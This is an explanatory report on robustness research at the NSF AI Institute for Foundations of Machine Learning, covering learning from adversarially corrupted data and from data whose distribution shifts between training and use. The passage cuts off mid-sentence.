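# Robustness Research at the NSF AI Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML)

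## What is IFML, and what does it mean by robustness?

The Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML) at the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin) studies the mathematics and algorithms of machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn rules from examples. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has funded it since 2020. Part of its work is on robustness, which means building models that stay accurate when some of the training data are wrong, when the data they are used on differ from the training data, or when the instrument that supplies the data changes.

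IFML says it was one of the first seven institutes in the National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes program, which has since grown to 27. According to NSF's announcement at the time, NSF funded five of the seven and the Department of Agriculture funded two. UT Austin (2020) put the award at $20 million and named the University of Washington, Wichita State University and Microsoft Research as partners. Adam Klivans, the computer scientist who led the bid, became director, and Alexandros Dimakis, an electrical engineer, became co-director. The university set up a Machine Learning Laboratory that year to house the institute.

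NSF renewed the institute in 2025 with another $20 million over five years. The partners now also include Stanford, Caltech, UCLA, UC Berkeley, Boston College, the Santa Fe Institute, and the University of Nevada, Reno, according to UT Austin News' *UT Expands Research on AI Accuracy and Reliability to Support Breakthroughs*. NSF provides the money in instalments and had committed $6.5 million of it by September 2025, according to HigherGov's public grant record, *Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning*.

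### Robustness in the two awards

NSF's original call for proposals, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*, listed "Trustworthy AI" and "Foundations of Machine Learning" as separate themes. IFML took its name from the second, and robustness entered its program as a topic in learning theory. The abstract of the first award (number 2019844), reproduced in the grants database Grantome, lists four research thrusts, and robustness belongs to the one on "learning with dynamic data". Datasets keep changing, so the institute was to find algorithms that can handle changes during and after training.

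The main emphasis within that thrust was "efficient robust statistics". Robust statistics is an older field that studies estimates that a few bad values cannot ruin. If a billionaire walks into a room of ten people, the average income in the room rises enormously, while the median hardly changes. The median of a single column of numbers is easy to compute. For data with hundreds of columns, some classical counterparts of the median resist bad points equally well, but the known exact methods for computing them take time that grows exponentially with the number of columns. Under its first award, IFML set out to find fast algorithms, with proofs, for estimators that many researchers had thought too slow to compute.

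The second award (number 2505865) runs from October 2025 to September 2030. Its abstract is about generative AI, systems that produce text, images or molecules. One of its four thrusts is to improve the "robustness and safety" of generative models by studying distribution shift, which is any difference between the source of the training data and the source of the data in use. The abstract no longer mentions robust statistics, and it now applies "safety" to generative models, where the first abstract had used the word only for robots and vehicles. Both abstracts include medical imaging, as the problem of recovering a picture from incomplete measurements.

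The research has changed less than the wording used to describe it. In 2026 Klivans and his colleagues were still publishing on corrupted training data, and their theorems were about simple classifiers rather than generative models. Klivans's practical concern about distribution shift is medical. UC San Diego's *Learning Beyond the Data* reports that he describes such shift as a major barrier to relying on models that predict disease across different patient populations.

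### Which papers count, and who wrote them

A paper counts as IFML work if its acknowledgments name the institute or either of its two award numbers. NSF sorts papers by the same numbers in its public repository. This rule is generous because an acknowledgment shows only that the award supported some of the work, and academics often hold several grants at once. The papers listed under the second award include one on robot soccer and one on a cooking assistant for blind people. Papers that members wrote before 2020 count as their earlier work rather than IFML work. The best known of these is "Agnostically Learning Halfspaces", which Klivans and three co-authors published in 2005 and which won a twenty-year test-of-time award in 2025.

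Klivans's CV (2026) lists him as a professor of computer science at UT Austin and the principal investigator on both awards. His interest in bad data predates the institute, since he held an NSF grant on learning under worst-case noise from 2010 to 2016. Much of the theory on corrupted data and distribution shift is joint work with two younger researchers, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan. Stavropoulos was Klivans's doctoral student and, as of June 2026, expected to join the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton that fall as a postdoctoral member. Vasilyan was a postdoctoral fellow at IFML and became an assistant professor at Aarhus University in Denmark on 1 August 2026, according to Rasmussen's *Assistant Professor Arsen Vasilyan*.

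Two others are in electrical and computer engineering at UT Austin. Sujay Sanghavi, an associate professor, lists himself as a core member of IFML. Constantine Caramanis, a full professor, has a looser link to the institute. His profile at the Greek research unit Archimedes, *Constantinos Caramanis*, says he has contributed to robust statistics and sits on the scientific board of the Machine Learning Laboratory, which houses IFML. The acknowledgments in his papers are therefore needed to tell which ones are IFML work.

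The imaging work involves other researchers, including Dimakis and Jonathan Tamir. Dimakis is now a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Archimedes' profile *Alexandros (Alex) G. Dimakis* still lists him as IFML co-director, but it also places him in Texas, so it may be out of date. Tamir works on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) at UT Austin and says he was promoted to associate professor there in 2026. He also co-wrote the institute's overview, a 2024 magazine article that presents his MRI methods as IFML research.

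### How a classifier is trained and tested

Suppose a clinic wants to flag patients with early diabetes. Each patient has an input x, which is a list of d numbers such as age, weight and blood pressure, and a label y, which is +1 for ill and −1 for healthy. A classifier is a rule that takes an input and returns a label. To train one, the clinic collects records of patients whose diagnosis it already knows, and a program picks a rule that fits those records.

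The program picks its rule from a concept class, a set of candidate rules fixed in advance. The standard example is the class of halfspaces. A halfspace has a list of weights w and a threshold t, and it returns +1 when the weighted sum w·x is at least t, and −1 otherwise. With two measurements per patient, this means drawing a straight line across a chart and classifying everyone on one side as ill. The most direct way to choose a rule is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which selects the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training records. The clinic then tests that rule by counting its errors on patients whose records were not used in training.

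All of this assumes that the training patients and the later ones are drawn independently from the same distribution D, which fixes how likely each combination of input and label is. The part of D that concerns inputs alone is called its marginal. In the clinic, the marginal is how common each combination of age, weight and blood pressure is, regardless of who is ill.

The assumption does its work in a short calculation. Write err(f) for the probability that rule f is wrong about a new patient from D, and êrr(f) for the fraction of training records on which it is wrong. By a standard theorem, a number of records proportional to d/ε² is enough to bring the two within ε of each other, for every halfspace at once and with high probability. Let f̂ be the halfspace that ERM picks and f* the one with the smallest true error. Then

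err(f̂) ≤ êrr(f̂) + ε ≤ êrr(f*) + ε ≤ err(f*) + 2ε.

The middle step holds because f̂ made the fewest training mistakes. The first and last steps hold because the training records are a fair sample of D. So the chosen rule is nearly as good as the best halfspace, even if that halfspace is imperfect. Agnostic learning means learning to do nearly as well as the best rule in a class when no rule in it fits perfectly. Theorists write opt for the error of that best rule.

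### Four kinds of failure

Corrupted training examples undermine the calculation because the training set is no longer a fair sample, so a rule can look good on it and perform badly in use. For example, a phone app might learn to name plants from photographs its users have labelled, and a prankster might upload a hundred pictures of poison ivy labelled as a harmless vine. In the harshest version that IFML researchers study, the adversary sees the whole clean training set and then replaces a fraction η of it, both inputs and labels. With 10,000 examples and η = 0.01, the adversary can replace any hundred. AI Institutes' *IFML*, on the national program's website, refers to this problem when it describes algorithms that recover from "deliberate attempts by adversaries to manipulate datasets".

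The test distribution can also differ from the training distribution, even when the training data is clean. For example, the clinic's model might be trained on office workers in their thirties and then used at a retirement home. If the link between measurements and illness is the same in both places and only the mix of patients has changed, this is called covariate shift. Even under this milder kind of shift, two halfspaces may agree on nearly everyone under forty but disagree on most people over seventy, and a learner can't tell which is right from young patients' records, however many it has. It needs something else, such as unlabelled data from the retirement home or permission to decline to answer.

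In the third kind of failure, an adversary picks the test inputs after training. A spammer, for example, replaces some words in a message and misspells others until the filter lets it through. The spammer reacts to the particular rule the filter has learned and needs only one message that works, whereas the retirement home's residents were not selected to fool anybody. A filter that is right on 99.9% of ordinary mail may still fail on every message written to beat it, so its average error rate is a poor guide to the spammer's chances. Neither award abstract singles out this problem, although the first mentions "robustness to perturbations", which could include it.

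Last, the measuring device may change or go wrong. For example, an app that recognizes birds by their song may be moved to a new phone whose microphone cuts off high notes. The songs are the same, but the recordings differ. This could be classed as distribution shift, but it deserves separate treatment because engineers often know the physics of the device and can write it down. If a signal x reaches the program as measurements Ax plus noise, where A describes the instrument, then a new instrument changes A but not x. Klivans, Dimakis and colleagues, in *Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML)*, attribute the fragility of many MRI systems to training that combines a model of the scanner with a model of human anatomy, so that a change of scanner settings spoils both. They propose keeping the two models separate. A patient who moves during the scan causes a related problem, because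 the A that the program assumes is then wrong.

### Guarantees, scores and running time

Researchers can support a claim that a method withstands such failures by testing it or by proving a theorem. If a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 test patients right, its accuracy on patients of that kind is about 95%, give or take 1.5 percentage points. Any model can be tested this way, however complicated it is, but the result covers only the conditions of the test. A theorem can guarantee that the error stays within a stated limit for every distribution that meets certain assumptions and every strategy the adversary might use. Rasmussen quotes Vasilyan on why such a guarantee matters when somebody is attacking: "It is impossible to know in advance how bad actors will behave". A method that withstands every attack tried in an experiment may still fail against a different one.

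Theorems have weaknesses too. They don't apply when their assumptions fail, and they currently cover mostly simple classes such as halfspaces. They also tend to bound error relative to opt, the error of the best classifier in the class. If the best halfspace misdiagnoses 30% of patients, a proof that the learned one misdiagnoses at most 32% doesn't make it useful to a clinic.

A method that needs little data may also take too long to run. The calculation above covers only data. With 100 measurements per patient and ε = 0.1, the formula d/ε² gives 10,000 records, up to a constant factor, which a large hospital could supply. But ERM then has to find the halfspace that makes the fewest mistakes on those records, and a halfspace can split 10,000 points in 100 dimensions in more than 10²⁴⁰ different ways. Faster search methods help on some datasets, but the problem is NP-hard in general. This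 means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Theorists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, for instance as the square or cube of that size.

A common way around the obstacle is to assume that the marginal has a convenient shape, such as a bell curve. The 2005 paper on halfspaces makes assumptions of this kind, under which its algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed accuracy. But these additional assumptions may be false, since real patients' measurements are not guaranteed to follow a bell curve. In a March 2026 talk at the institute, *Foundations of Reliable Learning with Imperfect Data*, Vasilyan (2026) described learners that check such assumptions against the data and output "I don't know" when the check fails.

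## Can a model learn correctly from corrupted data?

A model can learn correctly from corrupted data, up to an error that depends on how much of the data an adversary controls and what the adversary can change. Researchers at UT Austin studied this problem before IFML existed, starting with milder kinds of corruption than the institute now studies.

### Small errors in every column

Linear regression predicts a number, such as a patient's blood sugar, as a weighted sum of other measurements. The measurements form a table X, with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement, and the blood sugar values form a list y. Least squares picks the weights w that minimize the length of the list of errors, ‖y − Xw‖, where length means the square root of the sum of squares.

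Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, supposed that an adversary may alter each column i by adding a list of numbers of length at most cᵢ. They looked for the weights that do best against the worst such change, an approach known as robust optimization. For any weights w, they proved, the worst-case error is exactly

‖y − Xw‖ + c₁|w₁| + c₂|w₂| + … + c_d|w_d|.

This follows because the model multiplies any change to column i by wᵢ, so the change can add at most cᵢ|wᵢ| to the error. The adversary can reach the sum of these amounts over all columns by choosing changes that all shift the predictions in the direction of the existing errors. If the weights are 3 and −2 and both limits are 0.5, the adversary can add at most 1.5 + 1 = 2.5.

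When all the limits are equal, the extra terms are the penalty used in the Lasso, a popular regression method that Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. Statisticians like it because it sets many weights to exactly zero, which picks out a few useful measurements. (The usual Lasso squares the first term, which gives the same solutions once the penalty is adjusted.) Anyone who uses the Lasso therefore has some protection against small errors in the columns, and can set the penalty from the known accuracy of the instruments. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) presents the result as a standard theorem. Xu and colleagues also proved that a method that favours zero weights can't be stable, meaning that a small change to the training set may change its output a lot.

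The identity helps little against large errors. If a clerk types 700 instead of 70, the column changes by 630, and setting the limit that high would push almost every weight to zero. *The Trimmed Lasso* (2017) contrasts robust optimization, which guards against the worst of the bounded changes, with trimmed estimators, which are meant for data in which some examples are grossly wrong. Trimmed estimators search for a subset that fits well without those examples.

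### Training on the examples that fit best

Sanghavi's earlier work applied trimming to neural networks. In *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) noticed that a network trained on partly mislabelled data learns the correctly labelled examples sooner than the others. Their method trains a model on all the data, computes its loss (a measure of its error) on each example, keeps the fraction α of examples with the lowest loss, and retrains on those. It then repeats the selection with the new model. Finding the best subset is intractable in general, even for linear regression, so the method only approximates it and may settle on a poor subset.

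They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after mislabelling some of the training images. In the "random" tests, each mislabelled image got a random wrong label. In the "systematic" tests, all mislabelled images in a class got the same wrong label; for example, every mislabelled car might be labelled an airplane. They set α five percentage points below the true share of correct labels.

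| Kind of error | Share of correct labels | Accuracy, trained on everything | Accuracy, trimmed | Accuracy, trained on correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic | 60% | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% |
| Systematic | 80% | 80.2% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Random | 30% | 49.6% | 64.7% | 85.8% |
| Random | 70% | 73.6% | 88.2% | 90.7% |

The method also worked against backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds a small mark to some training images and gives them a false label, so that the network learns to assign that label to any image with the mark. After ordinary training, the network put 96% to 98% of marked test images in the attacker's chosen class. After trimming, it put at most 1.3% there, and its accuracy on unmarked images hardly changed. This result depended on keeping the early rounds of training short, because a network that trains for longer also fits the poisoned images, and their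 loss no longer stands out.

The user also has to guess how much of the data is clean. On a small set of handwritten digits with 30% correct labels, trimming raised accuracy from 80.9% to 84.5% when the guess, α, was five points too low, but cut it to 68.0% when α was fifteen points too low. The theory covers less than the experiments. For linear regression with enough clean data, Shen and Sanghavi proved that each round at least halves the distance to the true weights, apart from an error term that more data doesn't remove. The proof assumes the adversary can change outputs but not inputs. An attacker who knew the method could also choose bad examples that the model fits easily.

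Even without an attacker, trimming throws away some correct examples because they are hard. *Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data*, a 2025 paper whose authors include Acharya, Sanghavi and Dimakis, makes this criticism of a group of methods that includes Sanghavi's own. It instead uses the geometric median, the point whose total distance to all the data points is smallest. One bad point can move an average arbitrarily far, but an adversary needs to control half the data to do that to a geometric median. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the algorithm then picks images one at a time so that the average of its picks stays close to the geometric median of the whole set.

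On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the researchers gave 20% of the training images random wrong labels and kept 30% of the data. A network trained on the selected images reached 61.0% accuracy, against 48.5% for a rival method that keeps examples of medium difficulty. The advantage was less reliable when an attack had altered the images themselves. In one such test, again keeping 30%, random selection reached 52.9% and the new method 51.8%. The accompanying theorem bounds how far the average of the selected images can differ from that of the clean data, but not the error of a network trained on them.

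### When the adversary can change the inputs too

Before 2020, Caramanis and Klivans had each worked on regression with corrupted inputs and outputs. Since then, IFML has funded a series of papers on the same problem for classifiers. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies bounded contamination, the worst case described earlier, in which an adversary sees the clean training set and replaces a fraction η of it. The clean inputs come from a distribution D, and an unknown rule f from the concept class labels them all correctly. The learner must find a classifier that agrees with f on fresh inputs from D.

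They started from polynomial regression, the method used in the 2005 paper on halfspaces. A halfspace jumps from −1 to +1, but on typical inputs a polynomial of fairly low degree can approximate it. The learner finds the polynomial p with the smallest average of |y − p(x)| on the training data and predicts +1 wherever p exceeds a threshold. Wrong labels do limited damage because flipping a label changes |y − p(x)| by at most 2.

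A single wrong input can raise a polynomial's average error without limit. The polynomial p(x) = 1.5x − 0.5x³ roughly imitates the sign of x when x lies between −1 and 1, but at x = 100 it equals −499,850. If one of 10,000 training examples has x = 100 and the label +1, it alone adds about 50 to the average error. The constant polynomial 0 carries no information about the labels but has an average error of 1, so regression will reject p because of one bad example.

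Deleting inputs with extreme values is not enough. Fabricated patients might each have a plausible height and a plausible weight and yet all be very tall and very light, which shows up only in a polynomial that combines the two columns. Iterative polynomial filtering searches all such combinations:

1. Draw a reference sample of unlabelled inputs that are known to come from D.
2. Consider every polynomial, up to a chosen degree, whose average size on the reference sample is tiny and whose average square is bounded. Delete any training input at which one of them is enormous.
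3. Among these polynomials, find the one with the largest total over the remaining training inputs. If even that total is small relative to the number of examples, stop.
4. Otherwise, find a cut-off that the polynomial's absolute value exceeds at least twice as often on the training inputs as on the reference sample. Delete the training inputs above the cut-off and go back to step 3.
5. Run polynomial regression on what remains.

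Every pass deletes at least one input, so the procedure ends. Regression is then safe for the following reason. Let p be a polynomial that approximates the true rule. On clean data p is close to +1 or −1, so p² − 1 is close to zero. The filter also applies to p² − 1, so when it stops, this polynomial has a small average on the remaining data. The remaining bad inputs therefore can't make p huge, and they do little more harm than wrong labels would.

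The resulting error is at most 2η + ε, where ε can be made as small as the user likes with more data and time. Suppose η = 0.05 and there are 10,000 examples, so the adversary has replaced 500 clean examples with bad ones. If the filter removes 300 of the bad examples, it may also remove up to about 300 clean ones, because of the factor of two in step 4. The 200 bad examples that remain can cause about 200 mistakes on clean data. The learner also never saw the 500 clean examples that the adversary replaced, and may be wrong on all of them. This gives 300 + 200 + 500 = 1,000 possible mistakes, or 10%, and the total is the same however many bad examples the filter removes.

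Earlier efficient algorithms with comparable guarantees needed sandwiching polynomials, a pair of low-degree polynomials with a small average gap between them, one lying above the rule everywhere and the other below. Many classes of rules can be closely imitated by polynomials of much lower degree than any such pair. For regions with k flat boundaries, the exponent in the best earlier running time grew as k⁶, while the new exponent grows only as the logarithm of k.

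Klivans and colleagues also studied heavy contamination, in which the adversary can't delete anything but may add so many examples that the clean ones become a minority. If the full set is Q times the size of the clean part, their algorithm's error on clean data is at most Q times the share of the full set that the best rule in the class gets wrong, plus ε. With 1,000 clean examples and 3,000 added ones, Q is 4. If the best halfspace misclassifies 200 of the 4,000, or 5%, the error bound is 20% plus ε. If it misclassifies 1,000, the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. The algorithm can therefore tolerate many strange inputs, provided that some rule in the class fits nearly all the labels, including the adversary's. No algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a factor of two in general. The result requires sandwiching polynomials, and Klivans and colleagues proved that some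 classes without low-degree ones need exponentially many examples.

### From 2η to η

Under bounded contamination, no learner that gives a fixed answer for each input can guarantee an error below 2η. Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz proved this in 2002 using a simple case. Two candidate rules agree everywhere except at one input, and 10% of all examples are copies of that input. With η = 0.05 and 10,000 examples, there are about 1,000 copies, and the adversary relabels 500 of them. Whichever rule is true, the learner sees 500 copies marked +1 and 500 marked −1, so it can't tell the rules apart. If it answers +1 and the truth is −1, it is wrong on 10% of all inputs, which is 2η. A learner that instead tosses a coin each time the input comes up is wrong on 5% under either rule.

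Tossing the coin removes the risk of being wrong on the whole 10%, which matters when an adversary picks the rule. It doesn't give the learner any new information, and if the two rules were equally likely, a fixed answer would also be wrong 5% of the time on average. In practice, the learner could report "50% likely" instead of tossing a coin.

Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, showed that a randomized classifier can achieve η + ε for any class with a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity that is finite for halfspaces. Guy Blanc is at Stanford, and his acknowledgments name other NSF awards and a Simons Foundation award, so this is not IFML work. His idea was to ask, for each candidate rule c, how much corruption the adversary must have carried out if c were the truth. Every label that contradicts c would have to be the adversary's doing. So would any surplus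 of unusual inputs, for example if the training set had far more ninety-year-olds than D does. Blanc combined the two in one estimate:

η(c) = the largest value, over suspicious regions F, of (share of training examples that contradict c or lie in F) − (probability that an input from D lies in F).

He then looked for one randomized classifier whose disagreement with every rule c is at most about η(c). In the example above, both rules have an estimate of 5%, and only a fair coin is within 5% of both. The estimate for the true rule can't be much more than η, because the adversary changed no more than that, so the classifier's real error is at most η + ε. Blanc proved that such a classifier always exists, as a random mixture of majority votes among rules in the class. He had no efficient way to find it, even with an ERM oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that performs empirical risk minimization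 instantly.

In September 2026, the IFML-funded paper *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) supplied the missing algorithm. It replaced Blanc's search with online optimization, which makes repeated decisions and adjusts after each one. In every round, the algorithm assigns weights to the candidate rules and uses their weighted majority vote as its current classifier. It scores each rule by how far the classifier's disagreement with that rule exceeds the rule's corruption estimate, then shifts weight towards the rules with high scores.

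A lemma of Blanc's guarantees that the average score under each round's weights stays below ε. Standard results on online optimization show that, over many rounds, no single rule can score much better on average than the weights did. This includes the true rule, even though the algorithm never identifies it. The classifiers' average error is therefore at most η plus a small multiple of ε. The final classifier labels each point using the classifier from a randomly chosen round.

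With an ERM oracle, all of this takes polynomial time. But ERM is NP-hard for halfspaces, so Klivans and colleagues gave another version that works with low-degree polynomials and runs a new weighted form of the 2025 filter in each round. They came up with the idea of filtering inside the loop, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to complete the proof, and then checked it. An earlier version, written without AI, needed sandwiching polynomials.

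### What the guarantees cost

One objection to these algorithms is that they are too slow to run at a useful accuracy. For a single halfspace in d dimensions, the 2026 algorithm takes about d^(1/ε²) steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 measurements per patient and ε = 0.1, that is 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, steps. The algorithm still counts as efficient for any fixed ε, but the exponent grows quickly as ε shrinks. The 2025 filter had a larger exponent, of order 1/ε⁸, for regions bounded by several halfspaces.

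The algorithms also need to know the distribution of clean inputs, or at least have a trustworthy unlabelled sample from it. A hospital might have such a sample in old records that no attacker could have altered. The distribution must also be hypercontractive, which roughly means that a polynomial rarely takes values far above its average size. Bell curves and independent coin flips both meet this condition. Some of these requirements are unavoidable, because Blanc proved that a learner that must work for every input distribution can't guarantee an error below 1.5η (7.5% in the example), even with unlimited data. His algorithm for that case matches this limit and is efficient given an ERM oracle.

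IFML researchers have partly answered the question of running time. In *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) gave an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both d and 1/ε. It applies when each input is a list of independent +1s and −1s, with both values equally likely. Polynomial-time methods already existed for bell curves and similar smooth distributions, but they relied on geometric properties that such two-valued data lack. All four authors acknowledge IFML support.

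However, its error guarantee is much weaker, at η^a + ε for some constant a, where η is the noise rate. For the easier case in which only labels are wrong, the paper gives a = 1/25, up to a constant factor, and says this could perhaps be improved. At a noise rate of 5%, 0.05 to the power 1/25 is 0.89, so the theorem permits an error of 89%, while random guessing achieves 50%. To bring that term down to 10%, the noise rate would have to be 10⁻²⁵.

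The weakness comes partly from how the algorithm works. It finds the few inputs with the most influence on the label and learns their weights from a sample so small that it probably contains no errors. At this stage it treats the combined effect of the other inputs as bell-curve noise, and it estimates their weights afterwards. A sample large enough to be useful is likely to be error-free only when corruption is very rare.

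A fast algorithm with the stronger guarantee may not exist. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that, even when only the labels are wrong, getting within ε of the best halfspace on this kind of data in time much below d to the power 1/ε² would also give faster algorithms for learning parities with noise. Learning parities with noise means finding which inputs determine whether a count is odd or even when some of the answers are wrong, and researchers have looked for a fast way to do it for decades without success.

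## What can be guaranteed when test data differ from training data?

The theorems on corrupted data assume that the adversary controls only a fraction of the examples. Distribution shift has no such limit. The clinic described earlier trained its model on office workers but may use it on retirement-home residents, who could differ from them in any way. The clinic has no diagnoses for those residents, so its learner gets labelled examples from the training distribution but only unlabelled inputs from the test distribution.

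### A bound with two awkward terms

Let h be the classifier the learner chooses, and let f* be the classifier in the concept class with the smallest sum of training error and test error. That smallest sum is called the joint error, λ. On test data, h can be wrong only where f* is wrong or where h and f* disagree.

The discrepancy is the most by which h's disagreement with any rule in the class grows between training inputs and test inputs. If some halfspace disagrees with h on 1% of the office workers but on 30% of the residents, the discrepancy is at least 0.29. On the training data, h and f* disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding up these pieces gives the classical bound:

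test error of h ≤ training error of h + λ + discrepancy.

The learner can measure the first term but not λ, which depends on the missing test labels. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, points out that this is a problem for methods that reweight the training examples until they resemble the test inputs. Reweighting shrinks the discrepancy but can raise λ by any amount, and the learner can't detect the increase.

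Estimating the discrepancy takes no labels and only a modest number of inputs, but it requires a search over every rule in the class. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) reports that all known algorithms for this search take exponential time, even for halfspaces. In a seminar talk, *Efficient Algorithms for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans (2025) called this difficulty "the main stumbling block for efficient algorithm design".

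### Testing before trusting

Klivans and colleagues got around the obstacle by letting the learner refuse. In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), it either rejects the test distribution as a whole or accepts it and outputs a classifier. It must meet two conditions, each with high probability:

- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its classifier has low error on the test distribution. This means at most ε when a single rule in the class labels both distributions perfectly, and at most a constant multiple of λ, plus ε, otherwise.
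- Completeness: if the training and test marginals are identical, the learner accepts.

Completeness rules out a learner that always refuses. The definition assumes that the training marginal has a convenient shape, such as a bell curve, but assumes nothing about the test distribution.

Their first general algorithm compares moments, which are averages of products of a few input coordinates, such as age times weight. If every moment up to some degree nearly matches between the training and test inputs, the learner fits a polynomial to the training labels and accepts. Testing can take far more time than learning. For convex regions, ordinary learners need time of roughly 2 to the power √d at a fixed accuracy, while every TDS learner needs time exponential in d.

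*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gives a more focused tester that uses the classifier as well as the inputs. The method first trains a classifier h and then computes its Chow parameters, which are the averages of h's output multiplied by low-degree products of the coordinates. For example, one parameter might be the average of prediction times age times weight. The tester rejects if these averages, or the plain moments, differ noticeably between training and test inputs.

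Matching averages imply low error because of sandwiching polynomials. With labels of +1 and −1, the share of inputs on which h and a rule f disagree is (1 − average of h·f)/2, so the tester has to make sure that the average of h·f doesn't fall on the test inputs. It can't compute that average, because it doesn't know f. But suppose low-degree polynomials p_up and p_down lie above and below f everywhere. Then

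average of h·f ≥ average of h·p_up − average of (p_up − p_down).

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of Chow parameters and moments. If these match, the sum has nearly the same value on the test inputs as on the training inputs, where the gap between the polynomials is small. The tester doesn't have to find the polynomials, because the proof only requires that they exist.

It matters that the polynomial stays above f everywhere, because the bound then holds under any test distribution. A polynomial that is only close to f on average over the training inputs could be far from f at the points most likely to appear in the test data.

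When this tester accepts, the test error is at most λ + opt + ε, where opt is the smallest training error in the class. The 2024 paper also gives a faster, polynomial-time test for regions bounded by k flat surfaces, which mainly checks that few test points fall near the classifier's boundary or very far from the centre. This test accepts many distributions that are very different from the training data, but it tolerates a joint error of only about e to the power −k/ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. With two surfaces and ε = 0.1, that is about two in a billion.

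*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends TDS learning to some neural networks that predict a number instead of a class. For networks with one hidden layer of smooth units, the algorithm runs in polynomial time if the training inputs are bounded and hypercontractive (the condition on polynomials that the filtering algorithms also needed). The running time rises steeply for deeper networks, and the results treat the size of the network's weights as a constant.

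### A harmless shift that the tests reject

Suppose each input is a single number x, and the true label is +1 if x is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. Training inputs are uniform on [−1, 1] and test inputs are uniform on [0, 1]. A moment-matching tester rejects because the mean input is 0 in training and 0.5 in the test. The Chow tester also rejects because the average prediction is 0 in training and 1 in the test. Yet the true rule makes no errors on either set, and a learner that misplaced the threshold at 0.01 would be wrong on only 0.5% of training inputs and 1% of test inputs.

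Much smaller shifts can also trigger a rejection. If one test input in a million equals 1,000 and the rest follow the training distribution, the average of x² rises from 0.33 to 1.33, even though that input can add at most one error per million. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) identified this weakness in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* and removed outliers before testing. Their learners accept whenever the training and test marginals differ by no more than a small multiple of ε. This fixes the outlier case but not the earlier one, where half of the probability has moved.

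### Declining individual cases

PQ learning, named for the training distribution P and the test distribution Q, lets the classifier abstain on individual points instead. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) defined it for learners that output a classifier and a selector, which accepts or rejects each point. The probability that a test point is both accepted and misclassified must be small, and so must the probability that a training point is rejected.

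No learner can guarantee that it will reject few test points, because all of them might be unlike anything in the training set. But where the two distributions overlap, limiting rejections on training data also limits them on test data. In the example, test inputs are twice as concentrated on [0, 1] as training inputs, so a selector that rejects 5% of the training distribution rejects at most 10% of the test distribution.

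The same paper covers adversaries who choose test points after seeing the classifier. A spammer who finds one message that the filter gets wrong can send it a million times. A selector that uses only training data and checks each message separately has no defence against this, because the message may look ordinary. The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues instead uses the whole batch to search for a second rule that agrees with the classifier on training data but disagrees on many test points, and rejects the points where the two disagree. In a small experiment on handwritten letters, a variant trained on lower-case letters rejected mostly capitals or the adversary's repeated letters and was accurate on the rest.

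That algorithm calls an ERM oracle, the hypothetical fast minimizer from the work on corrupted data. Kalai and Kanade showed in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) that PQ learning for arbitrary distributions is equivalent to reliable learning, which researchers believe is hard even for simple classes. Goel and colleagues, one of whom had IFML funding, found the first efficient algorithms by assuming a well-behaved training marginal. Their algorithms require sandwiching polynomials with a small average *squared* gap, but for some classes the known polynomials of that kind have very high degree.

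*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, May 2026), an IFML-funded paper, removed the square. Its filter works like the iterative polynomial filter for corrupted data, but it removes test inputs and uses the training inputs as its reference sample. It also searches separately among the inputs that a trained classifier labels "yes" and those it labels "no", so its averages depend on the classifier's labels, as Chow parameters do. It removes test inputs only where a polynomial exceeds some threshold at least R times as often on test inputs as on training inputs. The user chooses a limit η on training rejections and sets R = 1/η.

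The selector applies all the accumulated cut-offs to new points. Each cut removes at least R times as much of the test distribution as of the training distribution. Since the cuts can't remove more than the whole test distribution, they remove at most a fraction of about η = 1/R of the training distribution.

The filter also correctly handles the earlier example, in which test averages on the "yes" region are exactly twice the training averages. With η = 0.05, R is 20, so a ratio of 2 does not cause the filter to remove anything. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use the same example to explain why they compare ratios. In it, no selector that keeps most of the training distribution could make the two sets of Chow parameters equal.

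The largest gains in speed are for rules more complicated than a halfspace. One example is rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or …" with s clauses, where the inputs are independent coin flips. At a fixed accuracy, the exponent of d in the running time falls from about √s to about (log s)². For rules given by the sign of a quadratic polynomial on the same inputs, the running time falls from exponential to polynomial. These improvements are theoretical. With a million clauses, ignoring constants, the exponent drops from 1,000 to about 400, and both algorithms are still too slow to run.

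Noisy labels weaken the guarantee considerably. Split λ into the training error and the test error of f*, called λ_train and λ_test. The error on accepted points is then at most

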